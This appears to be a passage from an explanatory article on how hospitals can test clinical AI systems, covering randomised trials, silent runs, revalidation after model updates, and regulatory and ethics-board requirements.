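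The hospital should also randomly assign a similar group to admission. Comparing deaths and lasting injuries in the two groups would show whether admission helps these patients. A count of heart attacks at home can't show this, because patients can fall or catch infections in hospital, and a heart attack doesn't always do more damage at home.

Sending patients home in batches would limit the danger. If the pessimistic reading is right, a hospital that sends home 100 at a time and waits 30 days before the next batch should expect four or five heart attacks before stopping, instead of 30. Stopping early for harm doesn't make the test easier to pass, because a trial that has reached three heart attacks has already failed. The drawback is that ten batches take ten months.

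Even so, the trial is hard to justify here. A doctor examined each of these patients and decided to admit them, and the hospital has already found heart attacks in 3% of them, so it would be asking people to accept a danger it has good reason to believe is real. If there had been only 20 heart attacks after admission instead of 300, a hospital could reasonably invite patients to take part. It would need their informed consent, because the system's proposal would determine where they spend the night. Patients who agree may also be healthier than those who refuse, in which case the result would overstate how safe the system is for the rest.

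Some safer tests could answer part of the question:

- **Review the 300 heart attacks.** Cardiologists could judge which would also have happened at home. If they are confident about more than the break-even number of 25, no trial is needed.
- **Shorten the stay.** The hospital could randomly assign disputed patients to a normal admission or to one night of observation with repeated blood tests. This doesn't test the system's own proposal, but it might save most of the bed space at much lower risk.
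- **Add a second opinion.** The trial could include only patients whom two cardiologists, working separately and without seeing the system's output, would also send home. The result would then apply only to such patients, so the live system would need the same two opinions.

Close follow-up creates a similar restriction. If trial patients wear a heart monitor at home and get a daily phone call, they are safer than patients who leave with a printed letter. A good result would support sending patients home with the monitor and the calls.

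### When the system changes

By the time a trial ends, the developer may have a new version of the system. *AI as an intervention* recommends trials that adapt as they run, but concedes that even these may not keep up with improvements in AI. The hospital therefore has to decide which evidence still applies to the new version.

Replaying the stored inputs through the new version is a good start, because the old score still applies wherever the two versions make the same proposal. Suppose they differ for only 1,200 of the 100,000 patients, all of whom the doctors and the old version would have admitted but the new one would send home. The disputed group then grows from 10,000 to 11,200. If the 1,200 are as sick as the pessimistic reading implies, the update would add 36 heart attacks, nearly half the doctors' total of 80. A report that the versions agree 98.8% of the time therefore gives the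 hospital very little information about safety.

Replay doesn't show whether the new version answers in time, so the hospital also needs a short new silent run. Korom and colleagues built the Kenyan tool so that the clinics could easily swap in another language model, but a more capable model could make the tool less useful if it answered too slowly. The clinics chose GPT-4o partly because it was quick, and judged that a model that reasoned for longer would give its advice too late.

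Evidence about how people respond to a system carries over least well after an update. If a new version doubles the number of warnings or rewords them, the hospital no longer knows how many its doctors will follow, and should go back to showing the advice to a random half of the doctors. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* lists changes that should prompt a team to consider revalidating an agent, including changes to its model, prompts, knowledge sources, interface and permissions. A new permission can matter more than a new model. If an agent could only draft refunds and can now issue them, the team needs new evidence even if the drafts haven't changed.

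Moving an unchanged system to another hospital raises the same questions. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that the performance of Epic's updated sepsis model at several sites closely followed how common sepsis was among the patients. Most of the model's alerts were still false alarms, which suggests that a buyer shouldn't assume an update has fixed a known weakness. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation* reports a modest fall in the AUROC of a model that predicts deaths after surgery. Its developers had trained it on inpatients and outpatients, but the live version covered only inpatients.

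The hospital should repeat the full silent run if the inputs, the patients or the moment of decision have changed so much that the stored cases no longer represent those the system will handle. For a smaller change, it can replay the stored cases, review every proposal that differs from the previous version's, and run the new version silently for long enough to check its timing.

### Silent evidence and medical regulation

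Regulatory authorisation doesn't settle the third and fourth claims. HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026) reports on a study of 1,357 FDA-authorised AI devices. Researchers had evaluated only three for clinical effectiveness, and only 2.5% had a link to a registered prospective trial. Even evidence of accuracy can be limited. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* found no published, peer-reviewed evidence of efficacy for 7 of 36 commercial systems that read eye images.

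The FDA's principles for machine learning in medicine, as quoted in *AI as an intervention*, call for testing that shows how a device performs "during clinically relevant conditions". A silent run fits that description well. But the principle concerns the device's performance, and *AI as an intervention* argues that monitoring performance alone is not enough, and that manufacturers' plans for updating their devices should also consider the effect on patients' outcomes.

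American hospitals also answer to their ethics boards. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* describes checks for bias between patient groups as a core requirement of these boards at the silent stage. Before a study moves on, researchers must also document how the system performs on difficult inputs, such as scans distorted by metal implants. These tests can include cases too rare to appear during the silent run.

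In England, results from a silent deployment can go into a formal safety document. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a National Health Service (NHS) shadow run of software that looks for signs of lung cancer. Because radiologists couldn't see the outputs, the local NHS organisation could approve the run as a service evaluation. The team then used the findings to choose the software's settings and to prepare a safety case under DCB0160, an NHS standard for managing the risks of health software in use. The team could learn from the shadow run how many X-rays the software would move up the queue, but not whether radiologists would read the remaining ones less carefully.
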